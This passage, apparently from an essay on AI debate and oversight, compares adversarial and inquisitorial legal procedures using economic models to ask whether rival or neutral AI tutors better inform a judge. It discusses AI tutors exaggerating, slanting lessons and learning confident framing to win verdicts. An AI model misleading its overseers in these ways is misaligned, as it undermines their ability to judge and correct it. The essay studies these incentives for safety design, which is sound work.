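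For example, suppose each side is equally likely to be right. Side A can prove its case 90% of the time when it is right, and side B can prove its case 50% of the time when it is right. If neither offers proof, the arbitrator should rule against A, since A would probably have had proof if it were right. The arbitrator then errs only when A is right but can't prove it, which happens in half of 10%, or 5%, of cases. An arbitrator who investigates alone and finds proof 70% of the time, the average of the two rates, has to guess in the other 30% of cases. Half of those guesses are wrong, so the arbitrator errs in 15% of cases.

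In this example, the gain comes entirely from the difference between the parties. If both could prove a true case 70% of the time, the arbitrator who hears them would also err in 15% of cases. In a 1996 draft, Shin attributed the general result to a related effect, that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last. Two tutors built from the same model would often know the same things, so a judge might learn less from their silence than an arbitrator does from the silence of unequal parties. The judge would also need to know which tutor should have had proof.

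A third argument is about effort. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) ask why an organisation might hire two advocates instead of one neutral investigator. They assume that nobody can observe how hard the investigator works, and that pay can depend only on the final decision.

Suppose a court can rule for A, rule for B or leave things as they are. A search for evidence on either side costs 10 and succeeds 40% of the time. If there is evidence for both sides, it cancels out and the court leaves things as they are. A neutral investigator earns 100 if the court rules for either side and nothing otherwise, because paying the investigator when nothing changes would reward doing no work.

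If the investigator finds evidence for A first, stopping is worth 100. Looking for B's evidence costs 10 and has a 40% chance of losing the reward, so continuing is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50, and the investigator stops. In 16% of cases, the court rules for one side when a second search would have found equally strong evidence for the other.

Now suppose the court hires an advocate for each side and pays 100 only to the winner. An advocate wins when its own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 24% of the time. Searching is therefore worth 24 − 10 = 14 to each advocate, so both search. Their expected pay also totals only 48, compared with 64 for the investigator.

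Rival tutors would have the same motive to look for evidence about r on both sides. But the case against the neutral investigator holds only if pay is tied to the decision. A developer can instead reward a neutral tutor for the judge's score on a comprehension test and check records of what the tutor looked up, so the tutor need not stop at the first convenient example.

The parties in these models do not present false evidence, but in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2009), parties can exaggerate. Suppose an arbiter expects damages of 10, and testifying costs a party 2 plus half the square of any exaggeration. If the true damages are between 8 and 12, neither party testifies and the arbiter awards 10. If they are 15, only the plaintiff testifies, claiming just under 16, and the arbiter awards 15, knowing how much plaintiffs exaggerate.

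Neither procedure is always better in their model, but the one in which the arbiter decides whom to hear does better when accuracy matters either very little or a great deal. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, also find that neither regime is better overall, because the parties have better information but an ideal investigator is neutral.

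Emons and Fluet's arbiter can correct for exaggeration because exaggerating more costs more, for example when experts charge more for greater distortions. A language model can write a slanted lesson as easily as a fair one, and a judge who is new to the concept doesn't know how much slant to correct for.

### How AI tutors differ from human experts

A human expert who exaggerates risks losing the respect of colleagues, and opposing lawyers can confront them with their earlier testimony. An AI tutor has no career to protect, and its developer may replace it within months. The developer could keep all of a tutor's lessons and let opponents search them, but a bad record would deter exaggeration only if it affected the tutor's reward.

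Human experts also testify under oath and can face prosecution for lying. A developer can penalise a model for false statements if someone detects them. However, perjury law does little to prevent misleading framing. For example, an expert can illustrate regression to the mean with r = 0.9, which makes the effect look small, without lying.

Opposing human experts have usually studied in different places and built separate careers, so a point they agree on in a joint report is more likely to be true than a point that two copies of the same model agree on.

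Another difference favours AI. In court, the lawyer who cross-examines an expert generally knows much less about the subject. In one experiment that Kovera describes for the Association for Psychological Science, 95% of attorneys said they would try to exclude an expert's testimony, regardless of the quality of the research. They also questioned the validity of the good study as often as that of the flawed ones. An AI debater or rival tutor could know as much about the subject as the model it questions, so it should miss fewer flaws, but the judge would still have to understand its objections.

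A neutral tutor is also cheaper than a court-appointed expert, whom the parties usually have to pay in civil cases. So the fact that judges rarely appoint experts under Rule 706 is weak evidence against neutral tutors, which a developer could use in every debate.

Unlike a trial verdict, which settles one dispute, a verdict in AI debate may also be used to train the models. An expert witness who learns that jurors like confident testimony might use that knowledge in a few dozen trials. If a tutor's reward depends on the verdict, training could reinforce the same use of confidence to win over the judge across many thousands of debates.
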